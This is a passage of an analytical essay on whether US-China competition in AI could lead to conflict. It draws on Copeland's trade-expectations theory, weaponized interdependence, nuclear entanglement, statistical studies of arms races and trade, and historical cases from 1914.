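Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, thought in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that both sides overrated trade, and that interdependence was a weak force for either peace or war. Close ties help countries understand each other, but also give them more to quarrel about. Germany and Britain were each other's second-best customers before they went to war in 1914. Soviet planners made huge factories depend on one another's products, and the Soviet Union broke up anyway. Waltz suspected that trade was more a result of peace than a cause of it. If so, a fall in trade between the United States and China may be a result of hostility, and restoring the trade would not end that hostility.

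### When a state expects trade to stop

Copeland responds to this dispute by arguing that governments consider future trade. A state has a reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it may fight even while trade is high if it expects its partner to cut it off. Copeland believes Germany did this in 1914.

In his example, a country has an economy of 100 before it trades with a rival, and trade raises this to 110. To get the extra 10, the country gives up some industries and builds others that need the rival's goods. If the rival then stops trading, the economy falls to 85, because the country can't run its new factories and no longer has the old ones. The economy is then 15 smaller than if the country had never traded.

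Let q be the chance that trade continues. The expected value of trade is 10q − 15(1 − q), which simplifies to 25q − 15. Trade is worth 7.5 when q is 0.9, nothing when q is 0.6, and −5 when q is 0.4. Suppose the state values war at −4. It prefers peace when 25q − 15 is greater than −4, which is when q is above 0.44. Below that, it prefers war, even though it expects war to bring a loss. The current amount of trade does not affect this calculation.

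The partner may need the trade much less. In another of Copeland's examples, a state gains 7 from trade and would lose 5 in a cutoff, so its expected value is 12q − 5.

| Chance that trade continues | Value to the more dependent state | Value to the less dependent state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | −5 | −0.2 |

If war is worth −4 to the less dependent state too, that state would prefer war only if q fell below about 0.08. Copeland agrees with the realists on this point when trade expectations are poor. Which AI leader is more dependent varies by product. China needs advanced chips more than the United States needs to sell them, and the United States needs China's rare earths.

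Export controls lower q even when they cover only a few goods, because the target has to consider what its rival will withhold next. Suppose both governments start with q at 0.9. Washington bans the sale of certain chips, and Beijing's estimate falls to 0.7. For a state as dependent as the one in the example, this reduces the value of trade from 7.5 to 2.5. Beijing then restricts a mineral, partly in retaliation and partly to show that it can. American officials lower their own estimate, and some want new controls before China does anything worse. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. The Asia Society recounts that in May 2025 Washington warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's chips violated American export controls, and Beijing responded by tightening its licenses for rare earths.

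Agreements can raise q again. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year trade truce on October 30, 2025, but that gives Beijing little information about trade after the truce ends. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* adds that Washington no longer treated its chip controls as non-negotiable. That could make Beijing more hopeful, since Washington might bargain the controls away, or less hopeful, since Washington might later bring them back to gain something else.

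Both governments have also tried to depend less on each other, which is known as de-risking. The Asia Society warns that this undermines the balance that made them step back in 2025. By Copeland's arithmetic, the effect is more mixed. Suppose that stockpiles and new factories reduce the dependent state's loss in a cutoff from 15 to 5, while its gain from trade falls from 10 to 6. Trade is now worth 11q − 5. When relations are bad (q = 0.4), that is −0.6, well above the −4 expected from war, so the state no longer has a reason to fight. But when relations are good (q = 0.9), trade is worth 4.9 instead of 7.5, so the state has less to lose by starting a dispute. The danger may be greatest during the transition, because the rival can see the preparations and conclude that a break is coming before its own preparations are finished.

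A war between nuclear powers would be much worse than −4. In the example, peace can never be worse than −15, so a state that expects to lose more than 15 in a war will not choose war, however low q falls. Fear of a cutoff, like fear of a rival's rise, is then more likely to lead to sabotage or a partial blockade than to open war.

Reviewers debated a later, book-length version of the theory in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). Patrick Shea objected that a country cut off from trade can rebuild its old industries and return to its starting level of, say, 100. Copeland replied that this takes years, and that by then its rivals may have reached 120 or 130. His reply is particularly strong for AI, because a country that spent five years replacing its chip suppliers could fall several generations of models behind.

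Benjamin Fordham thought Copeland had written a liberal theory without admitting it, since the value of future trade is the correct measure of what a state would lose by going to war. He also objected to Copeland's assumption that leaders think only of national security. Companies, not governments, earn most of the gains from trade, and some companies do better when trade stops. A ban on chip exports reduces Nvidia's sales but brings Huawei customers, so each government hears from businesses with opposite interests. If Fordham is right, q depends partly on which businesses have more influence.

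Copeland concedes that nobody can measure leaders' expectations accurately. He works from historical documents, and the equivalent documents for today's leaders are secret. His theory may therefore be more useful for explaining a crisis afterwards than for warning of one.

### Networks as weapons

When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies even if they had no presence in the United States. Washington could punish them because so much of the world's finance runs through the country. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that this kind of power comes from the structure of a network, and that a country's market size and its trade with any one partner don't fully explain it.

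A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a payment system is more useful when more banks belong to it. Early advantages therefore grow until most traffic passes through a few hubs. Companies build the hubs to save money, not to coerce anyone, but a government may later find that it has legal authority over one. Leaving a hub is hard because a bank that wants to switch systems has to persuade the banks it deals with to switch too.

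A government that controls a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Besides having the hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. With its allies, the United States could watch and block the messages that banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, it could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

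The AI supply chain has hubs that governments can use both to deny access and to conduct surveillance. Washington has needed Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's lithography machines from China, much as it needs allies to block bank messages. Cloud companies are more useful for surveillance, since a government could order one to reveal what a foreign customer does on the company's computers. New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* counts the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, among the hubs that customers find costly to leave.

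The liberal scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected the world's networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman answered that the imbalance reinforces itself, at least in the short to medium term. Events since then have partly supported both views. The American hubs have lasted, but China has shown that it has chokepoints of its own, above all in rare earths. *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman's 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, argued that other states were now using the same weapon against the United States that it had used on them. In the Foreign Press podcast *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints*, Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University calls the result a "race for leverage".

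This account predicts that AI leaders will fight mostly by watching each other and cutting each other off, and that each will look for ways around the other's hubs. It leaves open whether such measures replace violence or lead to it. Copeland's theory gives a reason to worry that they lead to it, because a state that has been cut off at a chokepoint will come to expect it to happen again.

### Systems with more than one use

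A government can reopen a chokepoint the day after closing it, but a missile or a destructive cyberattack may damage a network for all its users, including some that the attacker did not want to harm. Scholars call this problem entanglement and have studied it most closely in nuclear command systems.

In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton points out that the United States, and probably also Russia and China, increasingly rely on satellites, radars and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional operations. In a conventional war, each side would want to blind the other's conventional forces. Destroying one of these dual-purpose satellites would help, but it would also weaken the victim's ability to detect or respond to a nuclear attack. Acton calls this an incidental attack. The United States also saved money after the Cold War by keeping fewer backups, so losing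 any one system now matters more.

New weapons can make targets of systems that were previously safe. Early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missile launches, and enemies had little reason to attack them in a conventional war. But they would probably also be the best way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, which most ground radars would miss. If the United States armed itself with non-nuclear gliders, it would have a new reason to attack Russian warning satellites, and perhaps Chinese ones.

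The victim could respond dangerously for several reasons. It may mistake the loss of a satellite for the start of a nuclear attack, an error that *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), an earlier article by Acton, calls misinterpreted warning. Even if it understands the attacker's purpose, it may fear that it will soon lose its means of limiting the damage from a nuclear war and decide to use them while it can. Acton calls this period the damage-limitation window. According to a summary of Acton's article, spying can cause similar alarm because an intruder who has entered a warning network to read its data may also be able to switch it off.

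American analysts dominated the early debate about these dangers, although the misreading could just as easily happen in Moscow or Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, therefore asked Russian and Chinese experts for their views in *Entanglement*, by Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes the alarm over systems that can serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. States have already attacked such systems, and no nuclear war followed. Mixing the two purposes may even strengthen deterrence, since an attacker who can't be sure how many of the targets are nuclear may decide not to attack any of them. This argument is more reassuring about aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead than about warning satellites, because losing a satellite can leave a government unable to see what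 happens next.

The same reasoning applies to systems that armies share with the public. GPS satellites guide American bombs, and their clocks also synchronize phone networks. An army might also plan its supply convoys on rented computers in a commercial data center that stores records for several hospitals. An enemy that cuts the data center's power to delay the convoys may consider this a limited military strike, but the victim's government would have to explain to its citizens why the hospitals had stopped working.

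The same large AI data center might train a new model, analyze intelligence for the armed forces and run an assistant that millions of people use. After an attack on it, the victim could conclude that the enemy wanted to slow its AI research, blind its army before an invasion or frighten its population. Each interpretation calls for a different response, and the attacker may not be able to convince the victim of its real purpose.

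### How harm spreads

An attack can also harm people who have no connection with the target's military use, for example when the target is a shared supplier. A factory that makes chips for drones may also make them for cars and medical scanners, and its customers may have no other source.

Shared software can spread harm between countries without any physical damage. When thousands of organizations run the same program, a flaw in it exposes all of them, and malicious code that copies itself can spread beyond the country it was aimed at. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, disabled computers at companies around the world. AI models, especially open-weight ones, could carry the same risk because many companies build their products on copies of the same few models.

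Services that share a data center can all fail at once. Suppose that ten hospitals run their own computers and that each loses them on one day in a hundred. On most bad days only one hospital is affected, and the other nine can take its patients. If all ten move to one data center that fails equally often, they all lose their computers on the same day, and none can take the others' patients. Moving may still be sensible in peacetime, because large data centers usually have better engineers and fewer accidents than a hospital does. The case for moving is weaker in wartime, because an enemy chooses its targets and will look for the building whose loss would do the most damage.

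An attacker may not foresee how far the damage from an attack on a data center will spread. It can usually find out who owns the data center, but it will have more trouble identifying the customers and those who depend on them. If each company serves five others, an outage can reach 5 companies at the first step, 25 at the second and 125 at the third, but only the first five appear in the data center's own records. Backups may fail too, because two separate cloud services can rely on the same login system or undersea cable.

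### Whether the attacker holds back

Sharing a network may also protect it. Nye argued, as Farrell and Newman report, that states with connected economies and information systems are less likely to launch cyberattacks that could also hurt themselves. China rents large amounts of computing power abroad, so an attack on a foreign cloud company's data centers could stop Chinese projects. The United States has a similar reason not to damage Chinese factories that supply American companies. This restraint doesn't require trust or a treaty, and it works even if the victim could not prove who attacked it.

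A shared network restrains an attacker only if the attacker knows that it shares the network. Uncertainty about who depends on what can therefore deter an attack or make one more likely. A cautious government may hold back because it cannot tell how much of the damage would reach it, while a less careful one may consider only the links it can see and discover the others after the attack.

Restraint also weakens as countries depend less on each other. Export controls that deny China the best chips from Taiwan also reduce what China would lose if a war destroyed the factories that make them. De-risking has the same effect, since a country with its own cloud services and software can attack a rival's with less fear of harming itself. States with few links to the world's networks never had much of this restraint. North Korea could damage a foreign cloud provider with little harm to its own economy,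 and if it hid its role well enough, Washington or Beijing might blame the other.

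## Statistical studies of arms races, trade and war

Political scientists have also tried to test arguments about rivalry and trade by counting cases. Many use data from the Correlates of War project, which records wars and militarized disputes since 1816. A militarized dispute is a confrontation in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Most disputes end without a war, and researchers ask whether those that led to war followed more arms racing or less trade than the others.

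### Arms races and the escalation of disputes

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted smooth curves to each country's military spending, calculated how fast it was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' growth rates. He treated a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might play a central part in causing it.

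Much of this pattern came from the two world wars. Wallace counted each pair of opponents in them separately. If five powers fight three, this method can turn one war into 15 cases that all share the same causes. He even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. His index was also flawed because it multiplied the two countries' arms growth rates, so 25 percent and 4 percent scored the same as 10 percent and 10 percent. A country that was arming almost alone could therefore appear to be in an arms race.

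Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, tried to replicate the result with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, changing both the index and the way of counting wars. He found that only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that almost 77 percent of the wars did not follow one. In one of his tables, which covers 86 disputes, 3 of the 13 disputes with an arms race led to war, compared with 9 of the 73 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

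Diehl's result is weak evidence either way because it covers only 13 arms races. One more war would have raised the rate from 23 percent to 31 percent, and one fewer would have lowered it to 15 percent. His figures don't show that arms races are dangerous, but they are compatible with arms races doubling the risk of war.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination, and the link remained when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. In one test she applied Diehl's index to 257 disputes between major powers.

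| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

About 12 percent of the disputes in Sample's table became wars. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed one would have become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 if the disputes were independent. They were not entirely independent, because the same rivals had repeated disputes, so the true probability is higher.

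Even in this table, most disputes that followed a race ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no race before them. Lewis Fry Richardson, the English meteorologist who wrote the first equations for arms races, similarly found in *Arms and Insecurity* that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars from 1820 to 1929, though he suspected they had missed some.

### Whether the arms or the quarrel causes the war

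Governments buy weapons when they expect a war, so arms races would come before wars even if the weapons had no effect on whether war broke out. In that case, slowing the race would not prevent the war.

A table can make arms races appear to cause wars even when they have no effect. Suppose that 100 disputes are bitter and 400 are mild, and that bitter disputes become wars 30 percent of the time and mild ones 5 percent of the time, whether or not the two sides have been arming. Suppose also that arms races are more common before bitter disputes, preceding 60 of them and only 40 of the mild ones. The 100 disputes with a race then produce 20 wars, a rate of 20 percent, and the 400 without a race produce 30 wars, a rate of 7.5 percent. These hypothetical rates are close to Sample's.

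Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had classed as harmless were between countries that went to war within five years. This strengthens the link but doesn't show whether arms races cause wars, because a government that expects a war may start arming years before it. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to find out whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious.

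Studies that begin with a list of disputes have another weakness, because they omit disputes that never started. If arming deterred most opponents, only the most determined would still start disputes, and those disputes would often become wars. Arms races would then look dangerous even if they had prevented far more conflict than they caused. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this problem by identifying arms races without reference to disputes. It listed 71 races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993. *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, peacesciencer's documentation for a version of the data, confirms that number. Races made both disputes and wars more likely, and the study found no sign of deterrence.

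Gibler and his co-authors also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes, because hostility might have caused both the arms buildup and the war. This is a better test than a simple table, but no model can fully account for fears that leaders kept to themselves. Writers on AI sometimes overlook this limit. Katzke and Futerman, for instance, cite the study to support the claim that arms races can cause conflict, but its evidence is an association among conventionally armed rivals.

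Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes some of the difference in hostility. A small number of rivalries also produce much of the world's fighting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites one estimate that about 5 percent of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars. *Just Part of the Game?* (Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, 2011) examined arms races among rivals. According to Kempkey and colleagues, it found that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. The United States and China are already rivals, so these are the results that apply to them. But rivals differ in how soon they expect to fight, and those that expect war soonest have the most reason to arm.

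A recent study of military spending is more reassuring. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and found that a country that raised its spending was no more likely to be in a conflict over the next two or three years. An increase of 12 percent, about the average yearly change, was associated with a 2 percent lower risk of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in conflict 26 percent of the time, so this is a difference of only about half a percentage point.

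Benmelech and Monteiro argue that because countries arm when they expect trouble, reverse causation should make arming look more dangerous than it is, so the true effect must be at least as peaceful as their estimate. But economic growth could bias the estimate in the other direction, because a growing country can afford a larger army and may also be less prone to civil war.

Most of the decline they found was in civil wars. For pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct conflict between the two. A reduction of 5.3 percent after ten years appeared only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country helping the other's enemies. The same 12 percent increase was associated with a 3.6 percent lower risk for democracies but a 0.84 percent higher risk for autocracies, so the average may not apply well to the United States and China.

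### Trade and militarized disputes

John Oneal and Bruce Russett have produced much of the evidence that trade restrains states. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), which they wrote with David Davis, covers 1950 to 1985. It estimates that a dispute between two countries was 38 percent less likely when their trade as a share of GDP and the recent trend in that trade were each one standard deviation higher, a sizable but not extreme difference. A dispute was 35 percent less likely when both countries were democracies. Oneal and Russett's *The Kantian Peace* (1999) extended the analysis to 1885–1992 and again found a strong effect, so the Cold War alone can't explain it.

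Part of the 38 percent comes from the trend in trade rather than its level. This fits Copeland's argument that governments care about future trade, although a past trend is only a rough guide to what leaders expect.

Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She studied 1870 to 1938, when the pairs of countries in her sample had 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars, and controlled for shared borders, democracy, relative power and alliances. Extensive interdependence made disputes more likely, and trade was most likely to bring peace where two countries depended on each other about equally. She found no effect on wars, but with 14 wars in 14,341 yearly observations, only a very large effect would have shown up.

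The two sides studied different periods and measured dependence differently. Oneal and Russett compared trade with the size of the economy, while Barbieri compared it with a country's total trade. A country with a GDP of 100 might trade only 5, with 4 of that going to and from one neighbor. It would be highly dependent on that neighbor by Barbieri's measure (80 percent of its trade) but hardly dependent by Oneal and Russett's (4 percent of its GDP). Researchers also disagree about how to fill the many gaps in old trade records.

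The choice of countries also affects the results. Most pairs of states are far apart, trade little and have nothing to fight over. A sample that includes thousands of such pairs makes low trade look peaceful. A study can avoid this by covering only politically relevant pairs, meaning neighbors and pairs that include a major power, such as the United States or China.

In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) replied to Barbieri's later work, which had changed both the theory and the measures, and to critics of how earlier studies treated repeated observations over time. They reran their critics' specifications on data from 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduces conflict.

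The political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks that capital markets and economic development explain the peace that others attribute to trade. He argues that leaders of countries with open capital markets can show that they are serious without using force. If a leader's threat drives investors away, it hurts the country's economy, and a leader who persists anyway gives the rival a reason to believe the threat. The two sides can then settle with better information about each other, which removes one of Fearon's causes of war. Gartzke's argument also implies that restrictions on investment could harm peace more than tariffs on goods.

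A country's trade with the rest of the world may also affect its risk of war. The economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig argued that a country open to global trade depends less on any one partner and so has less to lose by fighting it. A Cato Institute research brief instead reports that global openness strongly favors peace. It also finds that trade between two countries matters more when they are neighbors, and that global openness matters more when they are far apart. If so, general openness would restrain the United States and China more than their trade with each other. De-risking would then be less dangerous if companies moved their business to third countries than if they brought it home.

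Peace can also encourage trade, as Waltz suspected, because companies avoid markets that a war might close. Russett and his co-authors found similar feedback between peace and international organizations, in which shared membership reduced conflict and peaceful pairs of countries were more likely to join the same organizations.

None of these measures captures a chokepoint, because a cheap but vital import such as rare earths barely affects the ratio of trade to GDP. To test the theory of weaponized interdependence statistically, researchers would need to know which products each country could replace, and how quickly. They would also need many cases, but the American chip controls on China date from 2022 and concern one rivalry.

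### Smaller wars and great-power war

Kempkey and her co-authors ask whether wars that do not begin between great powers could lead to a great-power war as AI improves. Such wars are common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Kempkey and her co-authors express the risk as a product of factors and judge whether AI would raise or lower each one, rather than fitting a model to past cases.

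Their Model A follows a small war step by step:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders de-escalate)

The first factor is a rate, so the answer is best read as the expected number of great-power wars over some period. Suppose that 20 smaller wars begin in a decade, great powers back opposite sides in a quarter of them, and a fifth of those produce serious pressure to escalate. If leaders defuse 95 percent of the dangerous cases, the expected number is 20 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. If they defuse only 90 percent, it doubles to 0.1. A small drop in the share of crises that leaders defuse can therefore raise the expected number as much as a doubling of the number of smaller wars.

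Model B covers the indirect effects of smaller wars, such as mistrust, broken norms and new weapons:

risk = instability effect × usual rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars don't change how dangerous great-power crises are, and anything above 1 means that they make those crises more dangerous. Kempkey and her co-authors judge whether this number will rise, but they don't estimate it. They use the scale on which British intelligence analysts assign ranges of probability to words such as "likely". A "likely" increase is one that will probably happen, but it could be tiny.

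Kempkey and her co-authors use the Cold War as their main evidence for Model A, but it is a difficult case for them because none of its dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They argue that the risk was high but successfully managed. They point out that American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally, which found that the promise failed to prevent escalation 41.4 percent of the time.

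This shows that the pressure was real, but the absence of a superpower war can't show how strong it was, because strong pressure with excellent restraint gives the same result as mild pressure with ordinary restraint. It also doesn't prove that the world was safe. If there were 36 proxy wars and each had an 8 percent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance that none did.

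On arms races, Kempkey and her co-authors conclude that wars such as the one in Ukraine clearly speed up military AI, but they call the resulting rise in the probability of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone video, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and lessons from the battlefield have spread among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The effect on the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favor attack, but in Ukraine cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armored assaults.

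Multiplying the factors also treats them as separate, although the spread of AI affects several at once. This can count the same trend twice. If the factors reinforce each other, the total will instead be too low. The study models neither problem. It is mainly useful for showing which judgments the answer depends on, above all whether leaders will still have the time and information to defuse a crisis.

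### Applying the record to AI

An index based on military budgets would miss most of the AI competition because it would exclude private investment, such as the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in one year. Competition in military AI might not meet the usual definition of an arms race. Paul Scharre, whom Kempkey and her co-authors cite, argues that spending on military AI is growing far more slowly than military spending does in an arms race.

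Newer data record technology directly. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Technology Data (v1.0)*, track which states had each of 29 weapons technologies, from percussion-lock muskets to armed drones, between 1816 and 2023. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes 31 technologies. These data could show whether the spread of new weapons leads to disputes. They record whether a state has a technology but not how good its version is, so two countries with armed drones look the same even if one has much better software. No existing data set measures an AI arms race.

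The way these studies measure conflict is also a problem, because lists of militarized disputes cover open threats and uses of force. They might omit a secret cyberattack on an AI laboratory, even though sabotage may be the most likely form of attack between nuclear powers.

Great-power wars are also rare, and none has taken place between two large nuclear powers. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended her earlier work to disputes between states of all sizes. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. However, she found no pattern of escalation among major states after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but the same years also brought two stable blocs and new international institutions, and there are too few cases to separate the effects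 of all three.

Arms races roughly tripled the chance that a dispute would become a war in Sample's 1997 table, but the same ratio adds less risk when the base rate is lower. Tripling an 8 percent chance adds 16 percentage points. If nuclear weapons have cut that chance to 0.1 percent, tripling it adds only 0.2 points. A war between the United States and China would be so destructive that even 0.2 points would matter, but the historical data cannot show whether arms races still roughly triple the risk.

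## Historical cases: 1914, 1941 and the Cold War

Counting disputes shows how often arms races came before wars, but not what leaders were thinking when they chose war or backed away from it. Historians can sometimes work that out from minutes, letters and intercepted messages. Writers on AI usually turn to the same three cases: the rivalry that ended in the First World War, the American oil embargo on Japan, and the Cold War. These cases are famous because they were extreme, so they can show how a mechanism works but not how often it operates.

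### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany's parliament passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to pay for a large battle fleet. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge, wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. A fleet that size would have a fair chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he hoped this would make Britain accept Germany as an equal. As Seligmann recounts in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), Tirpitz calculated that 60 German battleships would force Britain to build at least 90, more than it could afford or crew.

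Tirpitz was wrong about the money. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany had less of a lead to overcome. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year, and many people in Britain suspected that it was secretly building even faster. After a public scare in 1909, the British government ordered a huge building program and raised taxes to pay for its arms. Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online) counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction at the outbreak of war, against 26 German ones. Tirpitz would have needed 30 to keep his ratio. Germany had trouble raising taxes, and critics of the navy wanted the money for the army. By about 1912 Britain had in effect won the race, although Germany's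 naval leaders would not admit it.

Tirpitz built his fleet to put pressure on Britain, and British officials came to understand this, so the naval race was not a pure security dilemma. Fear on both sides then made the rivalry worse. Many Germans expected the Royal Navy to destroy their fleet in harbor without warning, as it had destroyed Denmark's in the Napoleonic Wars, and British readers bought novels about a surprise German invasion.

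Some naval historians doubt that Germany much worried the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. They argue that it feared French and Russian cruisers more and used the alarm about Germany to get bigger budgets. Seligmann answers that Japan destroyed the Russian navy in 1904–5 and that Britain's new battleships were all stationed facing Germany. Bönker's account is compatible with both views: British planners thought mainly about other threats and costs until well after 1906, and German shipbuilding became a main concern only later.

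Bönker does not think the naval race caused the decision for war in 1914. Diplomats had learned to work around it. But losing the race made Germany's elite fear that their country might cease to be a world power, and this made them more willing to take risks that July. A race in AI could likewise remain dangerous after one side had clearly won. Battleships were much easier to count than AI capabilities, since anyone could see them in a shipyard years before they sailed, but Britain and Germany still did not reach an agreement. When the British war minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin in February 1912, Britain wanted to keep its superiority at a lower price, and Tirpitz had enough power to block any compromise.

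### July 1914 and the railways

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum that no independent state could easily accept. Russia supported Serbia, France supported Russia, and by early August most of Europe's great powers were at war.

A well-known explanation is that railways helped turn this Balkan quarrel into a world war. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, so it planned to send most of its army west by train, defeat France, and then move troops east before Russia was ready. The plan would fail if France and Russia got too far ahead in mobilizing, that is, in calling up soldiers and carrying them to the front. Each government therefore had a reason to mobilize first, and once the trains were running on tight timetables, generals could hardly stop or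 redirect them. Railways also gave Germany a reason to fight soon. France and especially Russia were improving their lines, so Germany, like the declining state in the model of preventive war, would lose its advantage in speed within a few years.

Francis Gavin, in a chapter of Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), sets out this explanation but warns that historians are now less convinced that timetables dragged leaders into a war nobody wanted. Germany had drawn up its plan by 1906, and Europe then went through crises over Bosnia in 1908–9, Morocco in 1911 and the Balkans in 1912–13 without a general war. The plan existed throughout those crises, so it alone can't explain why 1914 was different. Gavin concludes that political quarrels caused the war, though railways left less time for diplomacy and the hope of a short, decisive war made leaders more willing to gamble.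 He also blames weak institutions, because rivals had no permanent forum for talks, and even allies and ministries in the same government often hid their plans from each other.

Gavin compares railways with cyber weapons, but much of his comparison also fits AI. Businesses built the railways for profit, and armies adapted them. Railways made countries richer and more dependent on one another, and they sped up war more than they sped up decisions about it. But everyone could see a railway, and nobody could mistake a mobilization or wonder who had ordered it. Software is easier to hide. A government that cannot see its rival preparing has nothing to react to, but once it suspects something, it has no way to check whether it is right.

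Training an AI model also creates less time pressure than mobilization did in 1914. Even a very large training run does not put an army on anyone's border, and a rival that learns of it usually has weeks or months to respond. A closer parallel to 1914 might arise once a crisis has begun, if each side has automated cyber weapons or drones that work best when used first.

### Britain's plan to break the German economy

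Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until the war, so 1914 is a standard example of trade failing to keep the peace. The historian Nicholas Lambert adds that British planners meant to use trade as a weapon. In his chapter for Perkovich and Levite, he writes that merchants stopped keeping large stocks once they could order by telegraph. Between 1893 and 1903, the average stock of wheat in Britain fell by 40 percent, and planners began to measure it in weeks instead of months. One authority estimated in 1903 that traders bought 60 percent of the wheat arriving in British ports while it was already at sea.

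London was the center of this system. British companies dominated undersea cables, marine insurance, merchant shipping and the financing of international trade. From about 1901, in Lambert's account, Admiralty planners studied how to deny these services to Germany while Britain went on using them. They wanted to start a panic in German banks and markets that would cause unrest and force Germany to make peace sooner than an ordinary blockade of cargoes would. The plan was an early attempt to use what Farrell and Newman later called a chokepoint.

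Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014), in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*, summarize Lambert's view, from his book *Planning Armageddon*, of what happened next. In 1912 a committee that included the prime minister and eight other senior ministers endorsed the plan, and the government later authorized the Admiralty to begin parts of it without further permission once war broke out. The Admiralty did so in August 1914, but political support began to crumble within weeks. British bankers and shippers who hoped to profit from selling to Germany pressed the cabinet to relax the measures. Cotton growers in the American South could not ship their crop to Europe and might have defaulted on their loans, three months before a midterm election. The cabinet gave way to these protests and fell back on a more traditional blockade.

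The reviewers praised Lambert's work in the archives, but other historians reject his thesis. In *The Short-War Illusion Resurrected* (2015), John Coogan calls the plan a myth and argues that flaws in Lambert's evidence and method make the claim untenable. Lambert relies partly on who attended the meeting and which powers they handed over to infer that ministers were committed to the plan, but a committee can approve a paper without meaning to carry out all of it. The plan also appealed to people who expected a short war, and 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025) reports that recent historians have overturned the belief that leaders before 1914 generally expected one. The plan might not have worked in any case. Harrison (2023), an economic historian, describes modern economies as resilient under attack, and notes that both sides in the First World War looked for a way to avoid attrition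 but ended up fighting a war of attrition.

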